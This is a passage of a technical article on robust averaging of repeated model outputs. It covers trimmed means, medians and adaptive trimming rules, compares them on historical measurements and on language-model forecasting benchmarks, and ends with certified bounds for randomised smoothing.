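The proof first compares the corrupted sample with the clean sample the attacker started from. If the attacker changes five outputs, each value that survives trimming lies between the clean values five ranks below and five ranks above its own rank. With n = 100 and k = 11, the trimmed mean of the corrupted sample is therefore at most the average of the clean outputs after dropping the 16 smallest and 6 largest, and at least the average after dropping the 6 smallest and 16 largest. Both bounds depend only on clean outputs, and the contamination term arises because each bound trims more from one end than the other.

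Trimming six outputs even at the lighter end protects against extreme values that are not errors, which a heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces. If one expects several times j outputs beyond some point, the chance that fewer than j lie there falls roughly like e⁻ʲ, so a margin of log(4/η) makes it unlikely that the cut lands far out in the tail. Between two fixed cuts, the outputs behave like independent draws from a distribution with a limited range, so by standard inequalities their average stays close to its expected value.

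No average can avoid the √c term. For example, one model might always output 0, while another outputs 4.6 slightly less than 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second model's outputs have a mean of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of about 1. An attacker who may replace 5% of a large sample can change every 4.6 to a 0, which makes the two models' samples identical. Any average then gives the same answer for both models, so it is off by at least 0.11 for one of them.

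Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, state the general result that both terms are necessary and that the trimmed mean achieves them up to constant factors. Lighter tails reduce the error from contamination. If the fourth moment is finite, c³ᐟ⁴ can replace √c (0.11 instead of 0.22 at c = 0.05), with a measure of spread based on fourth powers in place of τ. Oliveira and Resende's bound for the median of means stays at √c however light the tails are.

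The constant factors in these bounds can be large, though. Oliveira and Resende prove a related theorem for estimating many means from the same sample, and its constant is 768 at c = 0.05. For 100 normally distributed outputs, that gives an error bound of well over 100 standard deviations, when the actual error is a fraction of one. These theorems are useful for showing how the error changes with c, n and η, and for suggesting how many outputs to trim, but their bounds are too loose to use as error bars.

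### Clean data and small samples

The rule trims even when c is zero because the user is sure that no outputs are corrupt. For η = 0.01, it removes six outputs from each end, whatever the sample size. That is 6% at each end for 100 outputs and 0.06% for 10,000, so the trimmed share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

This tiny amount of trimming helps when the outputs have a finite variance but heavy tails. The trimmed mean's error limit grows with the square root of log(4/η), much as it would for normal data. For the untrimmed mean, finite variance alone guarantees only that the error is at most τ/√(ηn). At η = 0.01, this limit is 10τ/√n, compared with a constant times 2.4τ/√n for the trimmed mean. At η = 0.0001, the untrimmed mean's limit rises to 100τ/√n, and the trimmed mean's rises to the same constant times 3.3τ/√n.

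With ten outputs, the rule cannot be followed at η = 0.01, because it requires removing six from each end. At most four can be removed from each end, which gives the median, and four is enough only if η is at least 0.07. Even that guarantee assumes no corrupted outputs, since 5% of ten rounds down to zero. Allowing for one corrupted output leaves a margin of three and raises the minimum η to 0.20. A guarantee at η = 0.01 with c = 0.05 needs at least 13 outputs, and with exactly 13 the trimmed mean is again the median.

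Ten outputs are not hopeless, because the calculation in the table still applies and gives k = 3. It just promises less.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) gives a simpler theorem that doesn't require trimming more than the corrupted share. The paper studies bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among several actions and learn from the rewards. It assumes that the uncorrupted rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that an attacker who knows all past and future rewards can corrupt a share c of them. The error bound holds for any trimming fraction α that is at least c and less than one half. For normal data with n = 100, it limits the error to 1.6 standard deviations at α = 0.05, 3.2 at α = 0.10 and 11.4 at α = 0.25, with probability 0.9996.

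On normal data, raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 increases the variance of the trimmed mean by about 16%. The bound rises steeply with α even if no output is corrupt, because it assumes the worst about every trimmed output, so it doesn't show that trimming 25% is dangerous.

### Where a guess at c comes from

Users can estimate the failure rate from past outputs. If 10 of 200 failed, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. A cautious user would plan for 9%, which raises the safe k for 100 outputs from 11 to 16.

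An average over questions can hide a much higher failure rate on some of them. A model that fails on half its runs for one question in ten, and never on the others, also has an average failure rate of 5%. Trimming is unnecessary on nine of every ten questions and nearly useless on the other. The right amount of trimming depends on c for the question at hand, which can't be determined from a record of failures across many questions.

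Failure rates can vary widely even where people have studied them for years. Niss and Tewari cite survey research in which 1% to 30% of responses were careless, most typically 8% to 12%. Someone who trims 10% because it is a typical rate is unprotected against much of that range.

When errors are one-sided, an alternative is to stop trimming both ends equally. Niss and Tewari also analyse the shorth mean, the average of the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of the outputs. For the ten outputs from the previous sections (44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57 and 520), the shortest interval containing nine of them is 44 to 57, and the average of those nine is exactly 50. The shorth mean thus discards the bad output and keeps all the good ones. Niss and Tewari suggest that it may do better than the trimmed mean when the errors are mostly on one side and not very large. But it takes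 more computation, and the contamination term in its proved bound is 44% larger than the trimmed mean's at α = 0.10.

Setting α equal to c also causes trouble with confidence intervals if a gap separates the good outputs from the failures, because the cut then falls in the gap. Stigler warned about this situation. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) confirmed in simulations that this choice can give intervals with the wrong coverage. With a smoothly trimmed mean, α could safely be close to the contamination level.

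### Setting an efficiency target

Instead of guessing c, a user can decide how much precision to give up if nothing goes wrong. The efficiency formula for normal data, read backwards, turns that decision into a trimming level:

| Efficiency on normal data | Trimming level α |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.30 |

The efficiency target assumes that the good outputs are independent and close to normal, and it doesn't account for how many outputs are bad. A 95% target protects against one-sided outliers only if they make up at most 9% of the outputs. If they make up 15%, the average fails.

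Trimming less always improves efficiency on normal data, so it makes sense to consider other distributions too when choosing how much to trim. According to Jurečková and colleagues, a 10% trimmed mean is 94% efficient on Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about the same as on normal data. Trimming less would lower efficiency on the t-distribution, and trimming more would lower it on normal data. If the Cauchy distribution is also considered, the best compromise is about α = 0.27, which is at least 81% efficient on all three.

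### Letting the outputs choose

A user can choose the trimming fraction α from the outputs themselves. In *Some Flexible Estimates of Location*, Jaeckel (1971) proposed estimating the variance of the trimmed mean from the Winsorised outputs for each α on a list of candidates, then using the α with the smallest estimated variance. Jaeckel proved that for symmetric distributions and large samples, the result is as good as if the user had known the best candidate in advance.

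The ten outputs show what can happen in a small sample.

| Trimmed count k | Trimmed mean | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 47 |
| 1 | 50.75 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 50.25 | 1.91 |
| 4 (median) | 50 | 1.67 |

The rule rightly rejects the mean by a wide margin. It then picks the median because the two middle outputs, 49 and 51, happen to be close together. Had both been 50, the estimated standard error of the median would be zero, and the rule would choose it whatever the other eight outputs were. This is a practical concern because language models often repeat the same number. With an odd number of outputs, the estimate for the median is always zero, so the rule only works with an upper limit on α. With a limit of 0.25, it would choose k = 1 here.

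Jurečková and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data from Student's t-distributions, with 1,000 samples for each setting. They compared fixed trimming with versions of Jaeckel's rule that searched from α = 0.06 up to 0.25 or 0.44. These are the mean squared errors for samples of 25, where lower is better:

| Choice of α | 1 degree of freedom (Cauchy) | 3 degrees | 12 degrees (near normal) |
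|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.10 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Jaeckel's rule, up to 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Jaeckel's rule, up to 0.44 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.050 |

Fixed trimming at 25% does about as well as the adaptive rule on every distribution except the Cauchy, where adapting helps only modestly. This is because the variance of a trimmed mean barely changes over a wide range of α, so finding the exact best value reduces it little.

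Choosing the trimming fraction with the smallest estimated variance also makes the result look more precise than it is, because that estimate tends to be too small by chance. With the wide search and 25 outputs, the usual 95% confidence intervals had to be 42% to 56% wider to reach their stated coverage. Limiting the search to 0.25 reduced this widening to at most 11%.

The chosen α is a poor estimate of the best α. Jurečková and colleagues cite a result by Peter Hall that the error in this estimate shrinks only like n⁻¹ᐟ⁴, so halving it takes 16 times as many outputs. They attribute this slow rate to the hard cut, which makes the estimated variance change abruptly with α. If the weights decline smoothly instead, the error shrinks like n⁻¹ᐟ², and the intervals in the wide search needed corrections of only 1% to 19%.

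### What happens without symmetry

Jaeckel's proof requires symmetry because the trimmed mean that varies least is guaranteed to be the most accurate only when the outputs are distributed symmetrically. Jurečková and colleagues show that with skewed outputs, the error in the chosen α, which shrinks slowly, directly affects the average and can exceed the ordinary random error.

Suppose many outputs are drawn from an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1. The variance of the trimmed mean is smallest near α = 0.18, where it is about 21% below the variance of the ordinary mean. Jaeckel's rule would therefore set α near 0.18, giving an estimate of about 0.77, which is precise but too low for someone who wants the mean.

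*Robust Estimates of Location* (Jaeckel, 1971) considers one-sided contamination whose asymmetry fades as the sample grows. The bias then fades too, so mean squared error is a sensible way to compare estimators. This assumption doesn't hold if a model keeps failing at the same rate as more outputs are sampled.

### Hogg's rules, the bootstrap and validation

Robert Hogg's adaptive rules, which date from 1967, choose from a short list of averages based on how heavy the sample's tails look. An early version used the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is usually higher when there are outliers.

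Kurtosis does not always reveal outliers. If one output in ten is enormous, the sample kurtosis is about 8.1, well above the normal distribution's value of 3. If two in ten take the same enormous value, it is about 3.25, which looks almost normal. A rule that keeps the ordinary mean when the kurtosis is near 3 would therefore keep it in the second case, where the outliers distort the mean more.

The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing many new samples of size n, with replacement, from the original outputs. In *Bootstrap Choice of Tuning Parameters*, Léger and Romano compute the candidate averages on each new sample, then choose the candidate with the smallest average loss, measured from the centre of the original sample. This method needs no variance formula and evaluates each average at the actual sample size, whereas Jaeckel's rule relies on a large-sample approximation. For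 trimming, their theory still assumes symmetry.

Resampling also accounts for variation in the number of outliers. When one of ten outputs is an outlier, 26% of the new samples contain it at least twice, so trimming one value from each end leaves at least one copy in those samples. Under squared error, the bootstrap would choose the median for the ten outputs above.

Léger and Romano tested the simplest case, using the bootstrap to choose between the mean and the median. On samples of ten from a normal distribution, this method had only 5% more squared error than always using the mean, while always using the median had 38% more. On a second distribution, where the median was better, the errors were 2.01 for the mean, 1.47 for the median and 1.75 for the bootstrap method. The bootstrap method therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over the mean.

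Cross-validation sounds similar but performs badly. It leaves out one output at a time and checks how well the average of the others predicts it. Léger and Romano report that on large normal samples, with squared error, it picks the median over the mean about half the time, which is no better than chance. With absolute error, it did worse than a random choice that picked the median equally often. Single outputs are so noisy that the error in predicting them barely reflects small differences between averages.

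A validation set avoids that noise by using other questions whose true answers are known. The user runs the model n times on each question, tries several values of α and keeps the one with the smallest error. The outputs need not be distributed symmetrically, because error measured against the true answers includes bias as well as variance. However, the new questions must produce the same kinds of failure as the validation questions, at the same rate.

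Small differences also take many questions to detect. If the outputs are normal and centred on the right answers, confirming the 6% difference in variance between the mean and a 10% trimmed mean at two standard errors takes about 270 questions. Gross failures show up with far fewer, so a validation set is useful for showing that α is too low but poor for choosing between 0.10 and 0.15.

### If an attacker knows the rule

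The theorems for a fixed α already account for an attacker who knows its value. If α is chosen using the outputs, though, the attacker can influence the choice through the outputs they control.

An attacker can easily fool the kurtosis rule by making about a fifth of the outputs equal and enormous, because the rule then leaves them all in. Jaeckel's rule is harder to fool because enormous values that survive trimming also inflate the estimated variance, so an attacker has to use moderate values. If the wild output in the example were 61 instead of 520, a rule limited to α ≤ 0.25 would trim nothing and return 51.1, compared with 50.75 for k = 1. The damage is small, but the rule was supposed to guard against such outputs.

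A simple precaution is to make the smallest α on the list large enough to remove at least as many outputs from each end as the attacker can corrupt. The average then stays within the range of the good outputs, whichever α the rule picks. The attacker can still distort the choice of α and make the standard error misleading, and the user again needs an upper bound on c. Choosing α on a validation set with clean inputs has the same limitation, because little trimming may work best on those inputs but be too little for a later attack.

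### The cost of a wrong guess

Guessing c too high discards some good outputs, but the error can be unbounded if the guess is too low. The table quantifies both effects for 100 outputs. Its last three columns give the chance that the outliers outnumber the trimmed count, in which case the average can fail completely if the outliers all lie on one side.

| Trimmed count k | Efficiency on clean normal data | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.20 |
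|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 38% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 30% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.87 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 30 | 0.80 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Increasing k from 5 to 20 raises the variance on clean data by about 12%, which 12 extra runs per 100 would offset. If 10% of outputs are outliers, the same change cuts the chance of failure from 94% to 0.1%. For example, if the right answer is 52 and six of 100 outputs are 5.2 million, k = 5 leaves one of the six among the 90 remaining outputs, which adds about 58,000 to the average, while k = 6 removes all six.

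When it is easy to do more runs and the good outputs are roughly symmetric, trimming too much is better than trimming too little. An α of 0.20 to 0.25 is a sensible default when c is only roughly known. The case for extra trimming is weaker when the outputs are skewed, because it then adds bias. A user who wants the mean of skewed outputs has to weigh that bias against the risk that trimming too little causes a failure of unknown size.

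The Hodges-Lehmann estimator avoids the need to choose α. Bickel, in *On Some Robust Estimates of Location*, preferred it whenever the degree of contamination and the type of distribution are not known very precisely, unless the computation is prohibitive. For a hundred or so model outputs, the computation is trivial. But the estimator's breakdown point is fixed at about 29%, so a user who fears a larger share of failures still needs heavier trimming or the median.

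## Comparisons against known answers: measurements, expert forecasts and language models

Theory can rank averages only for a specified distribution. Researchers can also compare the mean, the trimmed mean and the median by applying all three to data with a known answer and seeing which comes closest. Statisticians have done this with artificial samples and old physical measurements, and machine-learning researchers now do it with forecasts of real events. None of these tests include deliberately corrupted data, so they measure only how accurate each average is when the errors are ordinary.

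### Artificial samples and historical measurements

Trimmed means did well in the Princeton simulation study that Hampel described, published by David Andrews and colleagues in 1972, unless the outliers were very distant. The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen every distribution. But a simulation can't show how often real data contain distant outliers, so anyone who prefers the mean can reply that real measurements are cleaner than the simulated data.

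*Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (Stigler, 1977) compared eleven estimators on twenty sets of real measurements. These included determinations of the sun's parallax from 1761 (a small angle from which astronomers calculate the distance to the sun), measurements of the earth's mean density from 1798, and measurements of the speed of light from around 1880. Modern values of these quantities are far more precise than the original measurements, so they can serve as the right answers. Light trimming improved somewhat on the ordinary mean, and the 10% trimmed mean was among the best of the eleven estimators.

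The difficulty with this test is that a fault in the apparatus or method can make a whole series of measurements wrong in the same direction. Albert Michelson's 100 measurements of the speed of light, made in 1879, are a good example. The table gives averages calculated from his figures, in kilometres per second.

| Measurements | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 299,852 | 299,852 | 299,850 |
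| First 20 | 299,909 | 299,920 | 299,940 |

The true speed of light is 299,792 km/s in a vacuum and slightly lower in air, where Michelson measured it. All three averages of the full series are therefore at least 57 km/s too high, which is about seven times the standard error of the mean. The averages differ from one another by only 2 km/s at most.

With an error like that in the data, luck can decide which average comes closest to the truth. Among the first 20 measurements the mean comes closest, but only because a few unusually low values pull it down, and a robust average resists such values. If Michelson's apparatus had given readings that were too low instead of too high, the median would have come closest.

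Stigler divided Michelson's 100 measurements into five sets of 20. According to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*, this was only for convenience, although several later researchers assumed that Michelson had worked in five batches. Michelson's report lists conditions that changed between measurements, so treating the measurements as independent draws from one distribution is only a first approximation. The five sets also share much of their error, so they are not five independent tests of an estimator.

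In 1982 David Rocke and colleagues revisited the question in *Are Robust Estimators Really Necessary?* and partly disagreed with Stigler. Twenty data sets, several of them from one experimenter, leave plenty of room for disagreement. Statisticians still disagreed afterwards about how much to trim, with some recommending 5% or 10% from each end and others 20% or 25%.

### Forecasts by people

Forecasts can also be checked against the right answer once the outcome is known. In *Simple Robust Averages of Forecasts* (2008), Victor Richmond Jose and Robert Winkler found that trimmed and Winsorised means of forecasts were slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean and less prone to large errors. They suggested trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts, and more when the forecasters disagree widely.

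Their forecasts were of quantities, which can be almost any size. Most recent tests use yes-or-no questions instead, and the forecaster gives a probability p that the answer will be yes. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where the outcome o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

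*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts on 200 such questions, many with several deadlines, from 500 members of the public and 39 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) later scored both the mean and the median of these forecasts. For superforecasters, with about eight answers per question, the mean scored 0.1123 and the median 0.1110. For the public, with about 49 answers per question, the mean scored 0.1586 and the median 0.1450.

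The public's answers probably included many careless ones, and on a scale from 0 to 1 careless answers do not cancel out. If an event has a 3% chance of happening, a careless answer of 50% is 47 points too high, but no answer can be more than 3 points too low. Careless answers therefore pull the mean towards the middle of the scale, while the median stays low as long as most people give low answers. Alur and colleagues did not report a trimmed mean for these forecasts. It would resist the careless answers only if they made up a smaller share of all answers than the share trimmed from the high end.

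### Repeated forecasts by language models

Language models can easily produce many forecasts of the same event. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system they built to do this with GPT-4. It searched for news articles, summarised them and made six forecasts per question, three from the ordinary model with different prompts and three from a version that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. They tried five ways of combining the six forecasts on 840 validation questions and chose a "trimmed mean" because it scored best.

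Halawi and colleagues' method finds the forecast furthest from the median, halves its weight and shares the other half equally among the remaining five. They acknowledge that this is not a trimmed mean in the usual sense. If the six forecasts are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.80, the ordinary mean is 0.25 and a true trimmed mean with k = 1 is 0.15. Their method gives 0.195, about halfway between the two. Since every forecast keeps some weight, the method has the same breakdown point as the mean. Their result is therefore evidence for reducing the weight of an outlier, but it doesn't show whether removing outliers would have worked as well.

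Karger and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three prompts each, for a total of nine forecasts per question. In a preliminary test on questions from Halawi and colleagues' collection, the median and the trimmed mean both scored 0.197, and two versions of the geometric mean scored 0.194. The test did not include the ordinary mean.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 0.178 on that collection, better than any of the combinations, while the other two models scored 0.207 and 0.214. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a real problem with mixing models of unequal accuracy. The best model supplies only three of the nine forecasts. If it disagrees with the other two models, the median falls among the weaker models' forecasts, and a trimmed mean removes some of the best model's forecasts before averaging.

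The most direct comparison comes from Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater. They ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times per question, and the model chose its own searches in each run. They used the ForecastBench questions that people had answered, counting each deadline as a separate question, for a total of 498. Their trimmed mean removes the lowest and highest of the ten forecasts, so α is 0.1.

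Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026) tested only the median. They drew five forecasts per question from the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 965 questions about news events. They then trained five versions of the model with different scoring rules as the reward and repeated the test on each.

The table collects the Brier scores. The questions differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

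| Study | Forecasts per question | Single forecast | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 6 | 0.1676 | 0.1656 | 0.1649 (own version) | 0.1651 |
| Karger and colleagues | 9 | – | – | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Alur and colleagues | 10 | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.1142 | 0.1138 |
| Turtel and colleagues, untrained model | 5 | 0.1861 | – | – | 0.1788 |

Combining several forecasts improves the score in every study that allows the comparison. In the five trained versions of Turtel and colleagues' model, the median of five forecasts beat the average single forecast by 0.0026 to 0.0038. The choice of average matters far less. In Alur and colleagues' test, the best and worst of the three averages differed by 0.0004, about a tenth of each one's improvement over a single forecast.

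### Why the averages finish so close together

The gain from averaging follows from a short piece of algebra. For n forecasts p₁, …, pₙ of one event, with mean p̄,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the average score of the individual forecasts. The first term on the right is the score of their mean, and the second is the variance of the forecasts around that mean. So the mean never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage equals the variance.

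The spread of the forecasts can therefore be calculated from the published scores. In Alur and colleagues' test, the mean improved the score by 0.0042, which implies a typical spread of √0.0042, or about 6.5 percentage points, between runs on the same question. In Halawi and colleagues' test, the improvement was 0.0020 and the spread about 4.5 points. When ten forecasts are this close together, their mean, trimmed mean and median must also be close.

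Because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, a wild value also does little damage. One run out of ten can move the mean by at most 0.1. Suppose nine runs answer 0.05 and one answers 0.95. The mean is 0.14, while the trimmed mean and the median are both 0.05. If the event doesn't happen, the mean scores 0.0196 and the other two score 0.0025, a noticeable but not disastrous difference. The choice of average matters much more when outputs have no upper limit, as in the OmniPred experiments.

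Random variation between runs is also a small part of the total error. Suppose the runs on a question are independent, with variance v. The expected score of a single run is then worse by v than that of the average of unlimited runs, and the expected score of the mean of n runs is worse by v/n. Averaging ten runs instead of using one therefore improves the expected score by 0.9v. In Alur and colleagues' test the improvement was 0.0042, so v is about 0.0047. Unlimited runs would have improved the ten-run mean's score by only about 0.0005, from 0.1140 to about 0.1135.

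By the same formula, five runs achieve 80% of the possible gain and fifteen achieve 93%. Alur and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a second, harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where the score fell sharply between one forecast and five and only a little more between five and fifteen.

A different average could still beat 0.1135, but only by converging to a better value than the mean does, since reducing random variation would not be enough. This can happen when the forecasts are skewed, as they often are near 0 and 1, and it probably explains the median's large advantage on the public's forecasts. The effect seems to be tiny among ten runs of one model.

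### Which differences are larger than chance

Karger and colleagues give the median's score as 0.197, with two standard errors equal to 0.024. That is much larger than the gap of 0.003 between the median and the geometric means, but it mostly reflects how hard the particular questions were, and every average was scored on the same questions. The right method is to calculate the difference between two averages' scores on each question and measure how much that difference varies. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one of which is better by the same tiny amount on every question. A paired test would detect the better model however much the scores vary between questions.

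None of the four studies reports a paired test of the mean against the trimmed mean or the median, but Alur and colleagues' data allow a rough one. With a spread of 6.5 percentage points and roughly normally distributed forecasts, the median of ten runs typically differs from their mean by about 0.013. That changes the Brier score on a question by about 0.009, up or down. Over 498 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0004.

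The observed difference between the mean and the median was 0.0002, half of that standard error. The trimmed mean usually lies closer to the mean than the median does, so the standard error of the difference between the mean and the trimmed mean is smaller, about 0.00015. The observed difference there was also 0.0002, which could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger in both comparisons because the 498 forecasts come from only 200 separate questions. Confirming a true difference of 0.0002 between the mean and the median at two standard errors would require about 8,000 independent questions.

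Alur and colleagues' own figures give another sense of the noise. They report the score of a single forecast on these questions twice, as 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. Those two numbers describe the same baseline and are 0.0017 apart, more than four times the largest gap between the three averages. (A single forecast is noisier than an average of ten, so the comparison exaggerates somewhat.)

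Halawi and colleagues' result is harder to judge. Their version of the trimmed mean beat the ordinary mean by 0.0007 on 840 questions. The standard error of that difference could be between about 0.0002 and 0.0007, depending on whether the six forecasts disagreed a little on every question or a lot on a few, so the improvement may be real. But they picked this method as the best of five with similar scores (it beat the median by only 0.0002), and a method chosen this way tends to look better than it is.

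Some of the other differences are better supported. The mean's advantage over the average single forecast doesn't need a significance test, because the algebra guarantees it for any set of forecasts. The median has no such guarantee, but it improved the score of all six models that Turtel and colleagues tested. The public's gap of 0.0136 between mean and median is also probably too large to be chance, although Alur and colleagues did not test it. For comparison, in their paired tests, a gap of 0.0145 between their full system and a plain o3 model was clearly significant (p = 0.0025), while a gap of 0.0034 between the system and the superforecasters was not (p = 0.15).

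### Errors that most of the outputs share

Most of the score that remains after averaging comes from the unpredictability of the events and the errors that all the runs share. Trimming can't remove a shared error, because the outputs it keeps are wrong in the same way as the ones it removes. It can't correct Michelson's speed of light for the same reason.

One such error is excessive caution. Alur and colleagues found that language models make forecasts that are too close to 0.5, so an event with a true probability of 0.85 might get a forecast of 0.6. They think this probably comes from training on human feedback. If all ten runs are too close to 0.5, any average of them will be too.

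The remedy is to move the combined forecast away from 0.5. Alur and colleagues convert the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiply by √3 and convert back, which turns 0.80 into 0.92 and 0.20 into 0.08. Applying this to the mean of the ten runs lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement 32 times the difference between the scores of the mean and the median. They took the factor √3 from earlier theoretical work and did not fit it to these questions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement.

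Turtel and colleagues found the same limit when they measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. The untrained model's error was 0.110 for single forecasts and 0.107 for the median of five, so the median hardly helped. Training the model with a logarithmic scoring rule reduced the error of single forecasts to 0.043. Taking the median of five forecasts from the trained model raised the error slightly, to 0.047, even though the Brier score improved.

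Runs can also share an error because most of them missed the same piece of news. Suppose seven out of ten runs fail to find a decisive article and answer 0.2, while the three that find it answer 0.9. The mean is 0.41, the trimmed mean with k = 1 is 0.375 and the median is 0.2. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.35, 0.39 and 0.64. The more robust averages score worse here because they give less weight to the three runs that found the article. An outlying forecast may be a mistake, but it may also come from the only run that found the key information. This case is realistic, since Alur and colleagues name missing information as one reason why individual runs are unstable.

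Averaging can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the numbers. A second language model can read the reasoning behind them, but this doesn't always help. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and try to produce a better one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and the transcripts suggested that it gave outliers too much weight. Halawi and colleagues' closest equivalent also did worse than every average they tried. Alur and colleagues beat the mean, with a score of 0.1125, by letting the second model search for facts on which the runs disagreed and replacing the mean only when its confidence in the correction was high.

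Users might hope to avoid common errors by asking different models instead of the same one. How much this helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If each of n forecasts has error variance v and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of their mean is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With ρ = 0.9, ten models reduce the variance by only 9%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 10%.

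In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) put 70 forecasting models into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker models together could match the best one in their group on ForecastBench questions. An equal-weight mean of two models did at least as well as both of its members in 66% of 1,121 pairs. Using weights learned from other questions raised this to 96%. Part of that increase may come from correcting hedging, since the learned weights did not have to add up to 1 and could scale the forecast up or down.

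Adding more models did not consistently help. With learned weights, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. The count was 12 for sets of three and 11 for sets of four or five. These counts are optimistic because Peng and colleagues searched for successful combinations on the same questions they used to score them.

They cite a likely reason from another 2026 study, by Aitchison and colleagues, which found that forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated. A somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes can then add more to a combined forecast than another strong one. This complicates trimming across models, because a trimmed mean is most likely to remove forecasts from the model that differs most from the others.

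## Proofs for smoothed models that use the mean or the median

Unlike the comparisons with known answers, randomised smoothing assumes an attacker, who may change the input by any amount up to a length r before the user adds noise. A proof has to cover every such change, but the user only needs to run the model on noisy copies of the unattacked input. If r is small compared with the noise level σ, adding noise to the attacked input produces mostly the same copies, so the model's outputs on the unattacked copies limit what its outputs on the attacked copies can be.

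### The lemma behind the bounds

Take any quantity h that lies between 0 and 1 for every input. Let H be its average over noisy copies of the unattacked input, and H′ its average over noisy copies of an input that an attacker has changed by a length r. Then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(H) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le H' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(H) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal value falls below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

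For example, let h be 1 when the model's output is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose 10% of the noisy copies give a wrong output. The attack does the most damage if the wrong outputs lie as far as possible in the direction of the attack, because attacked copies are most common there relative to unattacked ones. The worst possible model is therefore wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. That boundary must be 1.28σ from the input for 10% of the unattacked copies to fall beyond it. An attack of length 0.5σ moves the input to within 0.78σ of the boundary, which raises the share of wrong outputs to 21.7%, the maximum for any model that starts at 10%.

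*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves an equivalent statement, that Φ⁻¹(H) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. The proof shows that any other arrangement with the same average becomes more sensitive if some of its weight moves to the far side of the boundary. Cohen and colleagues use the same worst case for classifiers and show that their radius can't be improved using the class probabilities alone. The lemma doesn't require the model to be continuous. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, notes that the constant depends only on the noise level.

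### The mean of outputs with known limits

The lemma applies to the mean once the outputs are rescaled. If every output lies between l and u, subtracting l and dividing by u − l gives a number between 0 and 1. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, state the resulting bound. If the mean is m at the unattacked input and m′ at the attacked one, then m′ lies between the two values of

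$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{m-l}{u-l}\right) \pm \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The table gives these values for a mean of 50 and an attack of length 0.5σ.

| Known range of outputs | Lowest possible mean under attack | Highest possible mean under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 16.0 | 126 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 10.5 | 190 |
| 0 to 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 349 |

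The model's actual outputs could be the same in every row. Only the limits differ, and the bound has to allow for rare outputs at those limits. The bound loosens even faster when the range grows on both sides of the mean. For a range of 50 ± M, the mean can shift by 0.383M, which is 383,000 when M is one million.

The bound also depends on where the mean lies in the range, and is tighter near the ends. With a range of 0 to 100, a mean of 90 can move only as low as 78.3 or as high as 96.3, an interval about half as wide as the one for a mean of 50. Chiang and colleagues, who wanted to certify the boxes that a vision model draws around objects, point out that the bound is weakest for box edges near the middle of the image.

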